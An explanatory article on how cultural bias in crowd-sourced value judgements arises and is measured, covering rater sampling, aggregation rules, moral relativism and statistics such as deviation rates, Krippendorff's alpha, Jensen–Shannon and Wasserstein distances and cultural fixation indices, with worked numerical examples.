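# Cultural bias in crowd-sourced value judgements: how it is measured and what corrections have achieved

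## What is a crowd-sourced value judgement, and when is a cultural difference a bias?

A person makes a value judgement when they decide whether something is right, acceptable, offensive or harmful, rather than reporting a fact. Researchers, online platforms and AI developers often crowd-source these judgements by asking many people, called raters, the same question and combining their answers into one verdict. The raters are a crowd if anyone can take part, and a panel if the organiser recruits them to a set composition, such as equal numbers from two countries.

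Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) is part of a line of work that would turn choices like these into rules for machines. Social media companies have people label posts as hateful or acceptable, then use the labels to remove posts or to train software that removes them. AI developers ask raters whether a chatbot's replies are safe.

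Raters from different cultures often disagree on value questions, so the crowd's verdict depends in part on who answers. Some of that dependence is a defect in the procedure, and some of it reflects actual disagreement between cultures.

### From item to verdict

To crowd-source a value judgement, someone first chooses the items, which are the scenarios, statements or texts to be judged. They then recruit raters, ask them a question and record their answers. Finally, they apply an aggregation rule, a procedure such as a majority vote or a mean that turns many judgements into one verdict.

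*SimBench* (2025) describes a dataset called DICES, which illustrates the steps. In it, 173 raters from the United States and India, balanced by country and gender, judged 990 adversarial conversations between people and a chatbot. They said whether the last reply in a conversation was unsafe for any reason, such as harmful content, bias or misinformation, answering yes, no or unsure. Each question drew 72 responses on average. Reaching a verdict from these data still requires deciding how to count "unsure" and whether 37 yeses out of 72 are enough to call a reply unsafe. The choice of items also affects the results, since the two countries would presumably have agreed more often on ordinary small talk.

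Researchers tend to recruit raters where it is convenient. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), which compares the choices of language models with those of people, used 550 raters, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom because raters were available there. Answers were similar across the demographic groups recorded, which offers some reassurance about age and gender but very little about countries with hardly any raters in the pool.

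The wording of the question determines what raters are judging. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, raters gave each image two scores from 0 to 4, one for how harmful it was to them and one for how harmful it might be to other people. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a test of AI safety across countries, three bilingual raters judge whether each reply encourages harm, illegal acts or danger "within the legal and social context of the target locale". A rater could find a cocktail recipe harmless and still, without any change in her values, mark it unsafe for a country that bans alcohol.

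The way answers are recorded can change the outcome. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) lists rankings, approvals, grades and judgements about propositions among the forms an answer can take before aggregation. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how AI models should behave. OpenAI then had participants rate criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10, with the sign showing the direction and the size showing how much the person cared. A yes-or-no format would record only the direction. The result can also depend on how neutral answers are counted. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* uses ten raters per item and counts each neutral answer as half a vote for each side. If four raters favour an action, two oppose it and four are neutral, this method gives the action 60% support.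 Dropping the neutral raters gives 67%, while counting them as non-supporters gives 40%, so the action loses its majority.

### One hundred raters from three countries

Suppose 100 raters judge an act, and a developer will treat it as unacceptable if more than half of them say it is.

| Country | Raters | Raters who call the act unacceptable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 21 | 30% |
| B | 20 | 12 | 60% |
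| C | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| All raters pooled | 100 | 41 | 41% |

The pooled share is 41%, so the act passes. If the developer instead averages the three countries' shares, (30 + 60 + 80) / 3, the same answers give 57% and the act fails.

Both ways of counting have respectable precedents. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) contrasts "one individual, one vote" with the United States Senate, where every state has two senators regardless of population. The framers adopted this rule in 1787 to protect the small states. Strictly counting one vote per individual risks a tyranny of the majority.

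Neither 41% nor 57% can be called biased until a standard is chosen. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" in an older, neutral sense to mean deviation from a standard, and stress that the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Their example is a self-driving car that has learned only from traffic in Pittsburgh. It may have no statistical bias relative to driving in Pittsburgh, but it does relative to driving across the United States.

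The right figure for the 100 raters also depends on the reference, the judgement or distribution from which one measures deviation. If the developer wants the combined view of the three populations, and their sizes are in the ratio 70 to 20 to 10, then 41% is right and the country average gives C far too much weight. If the populations are equally large, 57% is right, and the pooled figure gives A too much weight because raters were easy to recruit there. If the developer sells only in C, the right figure is 80%. Cultural bias is therefore a systematic gap between the verdict obtained and the verdict that a named population would give, when the gap comes from sampling, measurement or aggregation.

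### Real differences and manufactured ones

The 50-point gap between A and C may exist because people in C disapprove of the act more. If so, a study that reports 30% and 80% has found a real difference, and "correcting" the gap would erase that finding.

It may also come from the sample. C's ten raters might all be people with good English and a fast connection who enjoy online surveys. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*, a report on teams that experimented with public input on AI behaviour, notes that some teams found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism correlated with more support for how AI models behave. Most of the teams had serious difficulty reaching people with limited digital access.

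The wording of the question may also distort the result. If the translation of "unacceptable" in B's language is a mild word, B's raters will apply it to acts they find merely rude, and part of the 60% will be due to the translation. Recruiting a thousand more raters in B would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Aggregation can favour one group even when every rater is well chosen and every question well understood. If group A supplies 70 of 100 raters and they all agree, A wins every majority vote, whatever B and C think. This result is unbiased as an estimate of the majority view in a population with the same proportions, but heavily biased as an estimate of what people in B or C would decide for themselves. The recorded answers look the same in all of these cases, so a gap between countries needs further investigation before it can be called a bias.

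### Is there a right answer to deviate from?

Many philosophers would object to using any population's opinion as the reference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines moral objectivism as the view that moral judgements are ordinarily true or false for everyone, and that evidence available to any reasonable and well-informed person sometimes justifies accepting the true ones. On this view, the reference is the right answer, which counting opinions can't establish. The gap between populations suggests that some raters are wrong, but doesn't show which ones. If the act is wrong, most of C's raters judged it correctly, the pooled verdict is an error, and adding raters from A would reinforce that error. If the act is harmless, most of C's raters are mistaken.

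Objectivists, who hold that moral questions have correct answers, also offer explanations for why people disagree about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) lists several. People who disagree about the death penalty often disagree about its effects, which is a factual dispute. Some moral views are unwelcome because they conflict with people's interests. Other disagreements are only apparent. Two societies may share the same moral principles but judge polygamy differently because they live under different conditions. Researchers can ask raters what they believe about the facts of a case to find out how much of a gap in their judgements is moral.

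Philosophers dispute how much moral disagreement such explanations can account for. In *Descriptive relativism*, Wong (1998) reports the relativist reply that they cannot account for disagreements over eating animals or the moral status of the foetus. Some evidence bears on whether moral disagreement would persist with full information and clear thinking. In the 1950s the philosopher Richard Brandt studied the Hopi and found that their basic moral attitudes differed from those of white Americans in ways he could not trace to factual beliefs. Later philosophers tentatively concluded the same about the "culture of honour" in the American South, which permits harsh responses to minor insults. Objectivism may still hold even if some disagreement is this fundamental. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch dismisses some of the arguments from disagreement and treats others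 more as challenges to realism than as refutations.

Objectivism is hard to apply in a rating project because the data don't include the right answers, and a developer who already knew them wouldn't need raters. A developer who doesn't know them might hope that a large crowd will find them, which Baum calls the wise crowd justification. He points out that this requires some notion of a better result, and that taking this notion from the crowd would be circular. A large crowd also helps only with mistakes that differ from rater to rater, so adding more raters from one country doesn't remove a mistake that raters there share.

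Relativists deny that one answer holds for everybody, but "relativism" can refer to two different claims. Descriptive relativism is the empirical claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morals, and that these disagreements matter much more than the agreements. Metaethical relativism holds that the truth or justification of a moral judgement is relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. Surveys of raters can be evidence for or against descriptive relativism, but they cannot establish metaethical relativism, because people can also disagree about questions that have one answer for everybody.

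If metaethical relativism is true, A and C may both be right about the act, each by its own standards, and the pooled 41% matches nobody's standards. The sensible reference would then be each culture's own judgement, and building a single worldwide verdict would be a mistake. But relativists would have to explain which group counts. A person has a nationality and a religion, and the two may be opposed on abortion; according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "there appears to be no objective map of the world" that would show which one applies. A poll may also be a poor guide to a group's standards, because a relativist can say that a society is bound by whatever its fundamental standards imply, and most members may be mistaken about that. The two raters in C who accept the act could be the ones who understand their own tradition. Relativism also doesn't protect minorities in the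 way people often expect, since most philosophers think it doesn't imply a duty of tolerance.

On a mixed view, only some moral questions have a single right answer, and ordinary people seem to lean towards a view like this. In experiments, people are more inclined to see a single right answer about robbery than about abortion, and more inclined to say that only one side of a disagreement can be correct when both sides share a culture. Raters may therefore differ over whether "unacceptable" means wrong for anyone or wrong in their own culture. Clearer wording in the questionnaire can fix that ambiguity, though it cannot settle the metaethical question.

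### Representing a population fairly

A developer can decline to take sides and aim only to reflect what a population thinks. This is social choice, which means deriving a group decision from individual views. The usual justification is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and that programmers have no special claim to decide for everyone else. Baum argues that this approach leaves the designer with more to decide than it appears to, because a society has no single aggregate view. It has many possible ones, depending on three choices.

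Standing is the choice of whose views count. Baum notes that about a quarter of humanity is under 15. Leaving children out shifts the result on any question where the young think differently, even if it may seem natural to do so. Measurement is the choice of how to find out what someone's views are. A committed environmentalist who drives fast expresses one view in a questionnaire and another in her driving, and either could be taken as her real view. Across 41 studies of how much people discount the future, the annual rates ranged from −6% to infinity, and Baum attributes much of the spread to differences in method. Aggregation is the choice of how to combine the views. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it most, so a vocal minority taught it to be obscene.

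These choices correspond to recruiting people, asking for and recording their judgements, and combining those judgements. The choice of items does not fit neatly into this scheme, though it is perhaps a part of measurement. Baum insists that designers must make these choices at the outset, since a vote on who may vote already needs an electorate. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) also doubts that social choice can settle them. It cites the "impossibility theorems" that began with the economist Kenneth Arrow, which show that any rule that consistently ranks outcomes from individual rankings must break at least one condition that looks mild and reasonable.

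Baum concludes that the procedural case survives only in a weakened form. That seems right about responsibility, but it is less damaging to the study of bias. Once a developer has named a population, a question and a rule, anyone can check whether the verdict matches what that population would have said, without first settling the metaethics. A verdict that matches can still be bad, because an unbiased procedure will report approval of something cruel if most of the population approves of it. Someone might also manipulate a society's values before anyone measures them, a possibility that *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) explores.

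### Why country stands in for culture

The raters in the example are labelled by country, as in much of the research. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) surveyed 57 papers on culture and language technology and found that 36% used nationality as a proxy for culture. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) calls country the most common proxy in the field. The reason is often practical. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) cites the available datasets and concedes that using country flattens diversity within countries. A better argument is that schools, media, laws and political institutions have mostly been national, so values might cluster by country too. Even if they don't, country is the right unit when the question is what a country's law or market will accept.

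National borders often don't match cultural ones. Britain, for example, created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises one benchmark that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label and another that treats Arabic as equivalent to "Middle Eastern culture". Switching to another label doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because language, region, nationality and demographic group capture different aspects of culture, as *CultureMINE* (2026) observes. It can also be unclear who counts as a member of a country. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* relied on people who identified with the target culture but lived in English-speaking countries, and acknowledges that this may have affected the judgements.

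The best-known estimate of how much values vary between countries comes from *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016), which pooled 558 studies of work-related values such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. Only 16–21% of the variation lay between countries, and the rest lay within them. Occupation, with just seven categories, accounted for about half of the variation in attitudes to unequal power. These figures cover four scales of work values, not judgements of particular acts. Each data point is also a sample average, so differences in method between studies may have inflated the variation within countries. In analyses of individual survey answers, however, country accounted for even less of the variation, at 1–7%.

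Country can affect the verdict even when it explains little of the variance in answers. In the example of the 100 raters, only about 13% of the variance lies between the three countries, but the verdict changes with how the countries are weighted. A modest difference between groups is enough to change the verdict when the total is near the threshold.

The country label does conceal disagreement within each row of the table. Suppose B's 20 raters come from two religious communities, ten from each, and nine raters in the first community and three in the second call the act unacceptable. B's 60% then describes neither community. The second community's 30% is the same as A's, and the first community's 90% is further from A's figure than C's is. A developer who gives B its own verdict would still be favouring one community's view over the other's.

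## How is the deviation between cultures calculated?

"Deviation rate" has no standard definition. Here it means the share of items on which one group's verdict differs from a reference or from another group's verdict. The groups can be countries or, as in B's case, two religious communities. Researchers also report agreement percentages, chance-corrected coefficients, distances between distributions of answers and indices of cultural distance, and these can rank the same groups in different orders. As early as 1988, a review cited in *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) compared 43 measures of agreement for unordered categories alone.

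### Counting different verdicts

The most direct measure is the pairwise label difference rate:

deviation rate (A, B) = items on which A's and B's verdicts differ ÷ all items that both groups judged

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, used it on CREHate, a dataset they built from 1,580 English posts. They took 980 posts from an older collection that mostly reflects North American users, and gathered the other 600 from Reddit and from comments on YouTube news channels, 150 each for Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. Five raters from each of those countries and five from the United States marked every post as hate or not hate, and each country's label was the majority vote of its five raters.

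Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7% of posts, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%. Average agreement across the ten pairs of countries was 78.8%, so the average deviation rate was 21.2%. All five countries agreed on 56.2% of posts.

In CREHate, the five countries split four to one on 25.5% of posts and three to two on another 18.3%, so they are not unanimous on 43.8%. A four-to-one split puts four of the ten pairs of countries at odds, and a three-to-two split puts six at odds, so the average pair differs on 0.4 × 25.5% + 0.6 × 18.3% = 21.2% of posts. If each country is instead compared with the majority of the five, the average country deviates on 12.4%. A summary of CREHate could therefore truthfully give the deviation as 44%, 21% or 12%. The 44% figure is especially hard to compare between studies, because adding a sixth country can lower the share of unanimous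 posts but never raise it.

Comparing countries by majority label ignores the size of each majority. If three of five Britons and two of five Singaporeans call a post hateful, the countries are counted as deviating. If all five Britons and three of five Singaporeans do, they are counted as agreeing, although the gap is twice as large.

The rate also does not show whether Singapore's raters are stricter than Britain's, more lenient, or strict about different things. Lee and colleagues therefore added McNemar's test, which compares the number of posts that only the first country's raters label hateful with the number that only the second country's raters do. The two numbers differed significantly in eight of the ten pairs of countries, so in most pairs one country's raters applied the label more often. The test would show no difference between two countries whose raters disagreed on a quarter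 of all posts if the disagreements were split equally in each direction.

### How much deviation would chance produce?

Two groups of five raters from the same population often reach different majority verdicts. Suppose 60% of a population would call a post hateful. A random group of five has a majority for "hateful" 68% of the time, so two such groups disagree with probability 2 × 0.683 × 0.317, or 43%. If 90% of the population would call the post hateful, the probability is 1.7%.

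| Share who would say "hateful" | Raters per group | Chance that the majorities differ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% in both populations | 5 | 43% |
| 60% in both populations | 25 | 26% |
| 60% in both populations | 101 | 4% |
| 90% in both populations | 5 | 1.7% |
| 70% in one, 90% in the other | 5 | 17% |

The two populations in the last row differ by 20 points, yet they produce a lower deviation rate than two identical populations that are nearly evenly divided. A researcher who picks contentious posts and hires few raters will find a high deviation rate between any two countries, or even between two groups split at random.

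A deviation rate needs a chance baseline, which is the rate expected between groups drawn at random from the same raters. To estimate it, Lee and colleagues ignored the country labels and drew two random groups of five from each post's 25 judgements. They took each group's majority and calculated how often the two majorities agreed across the whole dataset. They repeated this 100,000 times. The random groups agreed on 81% of posts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Agreement between the country pairs was 2.58 standard deviations below that average (2.62 in another passage of the same paper).

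That gap is about 2 percentage points. Countries deviated from each other on 21% of posts and random groups on 19%, so roughly nine tenths of the deviation between countries would have appeared even if people had been grouped at random. The gap varied widely between pairs of countries. Australia and Britain agreed more often than random groups, by 3.22 standard deviations, while Singapore and South Africa agreed less often, by 8.44 standard deviations, or about 7 percentage points.

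The number of standard deviations shows how hard a gap is to explain by chance, not how large the gap is. With four times as many posts, the standard deviation would halve, so the same 2-point gap would be about five standard deviations wide.

One weakness of the baseline is that its random groups mix all five countries, so it includes any cultural disagreement too. Comparing two groups of five Singaporeans would be cleaner, but that takes ten raters per country on each post, and CREHate has five. The regrouping also breaks up each person's answers. CREHate's raters judged posts in batches of 15, so one severe rater could change several of a country's labels, whereas the random draws spread that rater's answers across groups. This probably makes the standard deviation too small. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by shuffling the raters' demographic profiles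 and leaving each rater's answers intact.

Reshuffling cannot show that culture caused the deviation that remains above the baseline. Lee and colleagues recruited Singaporeans through Tictag, Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk and everyone else through Prolific, so differences between the platforms may explain some of the gap.

### Agreement within and between groups

Agreement coefficients build a correction for chance into the measure. A common one is Krippendorff's alpha:

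alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which Meg and Owen each judge ten items as 0 or 1. They agree on six items and differ on four, or 40%. Between them they gave fourteen 0s and six 1s, and two answers picked at random from those twenty would differ 44.2% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.400/0.442, or only 0.095, even though they agreed on 60% of the items.

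Alpha works with any number of raters, with missing data and with ordered scales, for which it weights each disagreement by the squared difference between the answers. The choice of weighting affects the result. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four raters give each of twelve items a value from 1 to 5. Their answers give an alpha of 0.743 if the values are treated as unordered categories and 0.849 if they are treated as equally spaced quantities.

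The correction is useful because much of the raw agreement can be agreement that a post is harmless. Among CREHate's four sets of local posts, average pairwise agreement was highest for the South African posts (78.5%) and lowest for the Australian posts (72.9%). Lee and colleagues also calculated an F1 score for the "hate" label, which is roughly how often a second country confirms the label when a first country applies it. The order of all four sets reverses on this score, with the Australian posts highest at 0.69 and the South African posts lowest at 0.66. Together, the two measures imply that an average pair of countries agreed that about 87 of the 150 South African posts were harmless, compared with 63 of the Australian posts, which raised the agreement rate for the South African set.

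Chance correction can also overcorrect when one answer is rare. If two raters each flag 5 posts out of 100 and share one flagged post, they agree on 92 posts, yet alpha is only 0.16. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, after Cohen's kappa, a close relative of alpha. Many journals nevertheless expect a coefficient of at least 0.6. Wong and colleagues argue that a fixed threshold is unreasonable for crowds with varied cultures and training, and report that values for judging toxic comments usually lie between 0.2 and 0.4. Within CREHate's five countries, alpha ranged from 0.344 in Singapore to 0.462 in the United States.

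A country's alpha measures only how well its own raters agree with each other. To compare countries, Wong and colleagues devised cross-kappa, which has the same form as alpha but uses only pairs of raters from different pools. They tried it on four million judgements of facial expressions by raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. Although these aren't value judgements, they show that groups can agree internally but not with each other. For "contentment", the coefficient was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but −0.03 between them, which is about the level expected by chance.

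Cross-kappa has its own blind spot, because raters who can't agree among themselves won't agree with outsiders either. For "awe", Mexico City and Budapest scored only 0.08 with each other. But they scored just 0.12 internally, so there was little agreement to share. Wong and colleagues therefore divide by the agreement available:

normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa ÷ √(agreement within A × agreement within B)

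For "awe" this comes to 0.69, a fairly close match between two noisy groups.

That correction is relevant to CREHate. Singapore and South Africa, the pair that agreed least, also had the two lowest alphas (0.344 and 0.351). Their majority labels, each based on five votes, were presumably less stable than the other countries', which would lower their agreement with each other even if their populations held the same views. The baseline of random groups reflects the average noise across all five countries, so part of that 8.44 may come from extra noise in these two panels.

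Prabhakaran and colleagues combine the two kinds of agreement in a group association index:

group association index = agreement within the group ÷ agreement between the group and everyone else

An index of 1 means that members of a group agree with each other as much as they agree with outsiders. Above 1, they agree with each other more. Below 1, the group probably contains subgroups that have more in common with outsiders than with one another. For 4,554 social media posts that 4,309 raters from 21 countries judged for offensiveness, Sub-Saharan Africa scored 1.36 and North America 1.31, both significant after correction for the number of tests.

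The index detects cohesive groups with their own view, but it can miss a group that differs from outsiders and is also divided internally. The region labelled the Sinosphere scored 1.00 because its raters agreed with each other no more than with the rest of the world, yet their agreement with the rest of the world was the lowest of any region (0.087). Within the region, raters over 50 scored 2.23 and those aged 30 to 50 scored 0.41. High scores also need careful interpretation, since the 2.23 is the ratio of two small numbers, roughly 0.14 and 0.06.

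### Distances between distributions of answers

One can compare how each country's answers are distributed over the options, rather than reducing them to a single verdict. For a yes-or-no question, the obvious measure is the difference between the percentages who answered yes in two countries. Total variation distance extends this to questions with more options. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in each option's share of the answers.

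Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the midpoint between them. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where KL(P, M) = Σ p × log₂(p ÷ m)

and the sum runs over the answer options, with p and m as each option's share in P and M. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Comparing P directly with Q by the KL formula would be simpler, but the result is infinite as soon as Q contains nobody who chose an option that someone in P chose. With small samples that happens often, as *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) points out.

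Jensen–Shannon divergence takes no account of the order of the options. Suppose everyone in one country rates a post 1 for offensiveness on a scale from 1 to 5, everyone in a second country rates it 2, and everyone in a third rates it 5. The divergence between the first country and either of the others is 1, the maximum. Wasserstein distance handles this case better. It is the least "work" needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving a share of the answers costs more the further it travels:

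W(P, Q) = Σ |share of P at or below k − share of Q at or below k| ÷ (number of options − 1)

with the sum over every option k except the last. In the example W is 0.25 for the neighbouring ratings and 1 for the opposite ends. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) prefers Wasserstein distance for ordered scales for this reason, and *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses it for ordered answers and a Jensen–Shannon measure for the rest. The price is an assumption about spacing. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the steps between categories needn't be equal. Going from "not offensive" to "slightly offensive" may be a bigger change of mind than going from "very" to "extremely".

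Values from different measures can't be compared directly. For countries A and C in the earlier example (30% and 80%), the total variation and Wasserstein distances are both 0.50, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.19. Some papers report the Jensen–Shannon *distance*, the square root of the divergence, which is 0.44.

With more than two countries, one also needs a centre to measure from. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) averages the countries' distributions with equal weight, calculates each country's Jensen–Shannon divergence from that average, and averages the results over countries and items. The choice of weights can change which countries count as deviant. In the earlier example, country A deviates from the pooled 41% by 11 points, B by 19 and C by 39. From the equal-weight average of 57%, A deviates by 27 points, B by 3 and C by 23, so A moves from the smallest deviation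 to the largest.

Distances between distributions preserve the size of the majority, which majority labels discard, but they are still subject to sampling error. A distance can't be negative, so when the true distance is zero, sampling error can only push the estimate up. Two groups of five raters drawn from the same population, split 60 to 40, will differ by 24 percentage points on average. With 100 raters in each group, the average difference is still between 5 and 6 points. The uncertainty around an estimate shrinks at a similar rate as groups grow. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, the confidence intervals for normalised Wasserstein distances were about 0.30 wide for groups of around ten survey respondents and less than 0.05 wide for groups of more than 300.

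The remedy is again to compare against a baseline. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) found a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.39 between labels from a set of language models and those from human raters. Random splits of the human raters diverged from each other by 0.35, so the gap between models and humans is smaller than it would appear from the 0.39 alone.

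### Indices of cultural distance

The measures so far need judgements of the items in question. Cultural distance indices come from general surveys of values, and researchers use them to predict or explain how far apart two countries' judgements will be. The most popular composite is the Kogut–Singh index from 1988. It starts from country scores on the dimensions of the psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power, which he first derived from surveys of IBM staff between 1967 and 1973:

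distance (A, B) = average over the dimensions of (A's score − B's score)² ÷ variance of that dimension's scores across countries

Lee and colleagues compared this index with CREHate and found that pairs of countries with a greater cultural distance agreed less about hate speech, with a correlation of −0.66 (p = 0.039). This is weaker evidence for the index than it seems, because the ten pairs come from only five countries and so aren't independent observations. All four pairs that include Singapore have distances above 2 and the other six are below 0.5, so the correlation mostly reflects a contrast between Singapore and the other four countries. The index fails among Singapore's four pairs, where South Africa has the smallest cultural distance from Singapore but agreed with it least.

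Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond WEIRD Psychology*, object to any distance between averages. Brazil and Turkey score 38 and 37 on individualism and look alike on most of Hofstede's dimensions, but Brazilians vary much more in what they believe. The authors' alternative, the cultural fixation index, borrows a statistic that population geneticists use to tell how separate two populations are. Survey questions take the place of genes and answers take the place of gene variants:

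fixation index = (H total − H within) ÷ H total

H total is the probability that two people drawn from the combined populations give different answers, and H within is the same probability for two people from the same population. The index is 0 when the two populations answer identically and 1 when each is unanimous but their answers differ. If 30% of one population and 80% of the other answer yes to a question, the index is 0.25, with the populations weighted equally. The index measures the share of variation in answers that lies between populations, averaged over many questions.

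Muthukrishna and colleagues calculated each country's distance from the United States using World Values Survey answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries. Canada is at 0.026, Great Britain at 0.046, China at 0.150 and Egypt at 0.234. Singapore is at 0.038, slightly nearer than Britain, and the confidence intervals for the two don't overlap. On the older Kogut–Singh index, however, Singapore is about eight times as far from the United States as Britain is. American raters in CREHate agreed with British raters on 82% of posts and with Singaporean raters on 77%, which fits the Kogut–Singh index better. But one comparison isn't enough to show which measure is better, and neither was designed to predict judgements of hate speech.

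The fixation index also has limits. Muthukrishna and colleagues merged "strongly agree" with "agree" and "very important" with "rather important" to keep national habits of answering from affecting the result. This means that two countries that differ only in how strongly they hold a view are treated as identical. Also, a list of distances from one country doesn't show how far the others are from each other. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States (0.115 and 0.102), but the distance between them is 0.261, which is greater than the distance between Egypt and the United States.

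*Machine Learning Culture* instead defines the distance between two countries as how accurately an algorithm can tell which of them a survey respondent belongs to. Accuracy averaged 95.5% over 59 comparisons with the United States. It can be this high even if most variation in work values lies within countries, as Taras and colleagues found, because many small differences on separate questions can add up to a recognisable profile. The accuracies correlate at 0.76 with fixation indices for the United States, but the two measures disagree about some countries. India, for example, is among the countries most distant from the United States by classification, but its fixation index of 0.093 makes it nearer than Sweden.

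### Separating size from pattern

Two sets of national results can differ because one exaggerates the differences between countries or because it ranks the wrong countries highest. Unlike a single distance, profile measures can tell these cases apart. They compare a reference table of each society's average judgement of each item with a second table meant to reproduce it, such as the averages from an online crowd.

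*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses such measures to score language models. It compares them with a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours are in each of 10 situations (150 scenarios).

For each scenario, the size measure is the standard deviation across societies in the second table divided by the standard deviation across societies in the reference. A ratio of 0.5 means that the second table shows differences half as large as the real ones. The ratio doesn't depend on which society has which value, so swapping the labels for Norway and Egypt wouldn't change it.

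The pattern measure is a correlation across societies, again calculated separately for each scenario. It is high when the same societies are strict in both tables, and it stays the same if every difference between societies doubles. Neither measure detects a constant shift, such as a crowd that rates everything half a point too harshly, so Eriksson and colleagues also report the average signed difference.

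The correlation has to be calculated separately for each scenario. Nearly everyone finds laughing more appropriate at a party than at a funeral, and in a single correlation pooled across all societies and scenarios, this shared knowledge produces a high figure even when the second table has the differences between societies entirely wrong. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reports a pooled correlation over 1,260 combinations of country and question only as a counterexample.

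Eriksson and colleagues also turn the comparison round and ask how well one society's peculiarities come through. They first subtract each scenario's average over all societies, in both tables. What remains is the society's deviation, meaning how much more or less acceptable than usual its people find each scenario. Deviation accuracy is the correlation between the two tables' deviations for that society. Deviation recovery is the slope of the line that predicts the second table's deviations from the reference's. The two are linked:

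deviation recovery = deviation accuracy × (spread of the second table's deviations ÷ spread of the reference's)

A recovery of 0.5 can therefore arise in different ways. Every deviation in the second table may have the right direction but half its true size, which gives an accuracy of 1. Alternatively, the deviations may be as large as the real ones but only loosely related to them, which gives an accuracy of 0.5. Doubling the deviations would correct the table in the first case but make it worse in the second.

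*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) makes a similar separation for the difference between two countries on six value indices. It reports the share of the true difference that an estimate covers, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true differences, and the relative discrepancy, which is the length of the error divided by the length of the true difference. Suppose the countries differ by 10 points on one index and not at all on the others, and an estimate gets that difference right but adds a false 10-point difference on another index. The estimate covers 100% of the true difference, but its relative discrepancy is also 100%, the same as for an estimate that shows no difference between the countries.

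Sampling noise distorts profile measures too. It widens the spread of a survey's averages, because some societies look extreme by chance, and it weakens correlations. Eriksson and colleagues split each society's respondents into two halves and use the agreement between the halves to correct both the spread and the correlations. Their correction to the correlations is also the basis of normalised cross-kappa, and it comes from a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904.

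### Five acts judged in three countries

Suppose 100 raters in each of three countries, D, E and F, judge five acts. The table gives the share who call each act unacceptable.

| Act | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 47% | 95% |
| 2 | 46% | 53% | 10% |
| 3 | 55% | 48% | 90% |
| 4 | 44% | 45% | 8% |
| 5 | 85% | 88% | 55% |

By majority verdict, D and E differ on acts 1, 2 and 3, a deviation rate of 60%. D and F never differ, so their rate is zero. The average gap between the percentages gives the opposite ranking, with 4.6 points between D and E and 36 points between D and F. For yes-or-no answers, this gap equals both the total variation distance and the Wasserstein distance.

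For a platform that bans whatever a majority condemns, the deviation rate measures how often its rulings would change if it hired raters in E instead of D. The average gap measures how differently the two populations see these acts. D and E may not differ at all, since two samples of 100 from one evenly divided population would typically be 5 or 6 points apart. The platform's rulings would still change on three acts out of five, because a tiny difference near 50% can reverse the majority.

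If the platform instead bans only acts that two thirds of raters condemn, D and E agree on every act, while D and F differ on acts 1, 3 and 5. Changing the threshold swaps the two deviation rates, even though the ratings in all three countries stay the same.

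## How large are the differences, and how much of them is due to culture?

In most large studies, people in different countries lean the same way on moral questions but differ in how strongly. The differences between countries are also small compared with the differences between people in the same country. Countries can still reach opposite verdicts on particular items, and some kinds of item divide them much more than others.

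### The same direction, with different strength

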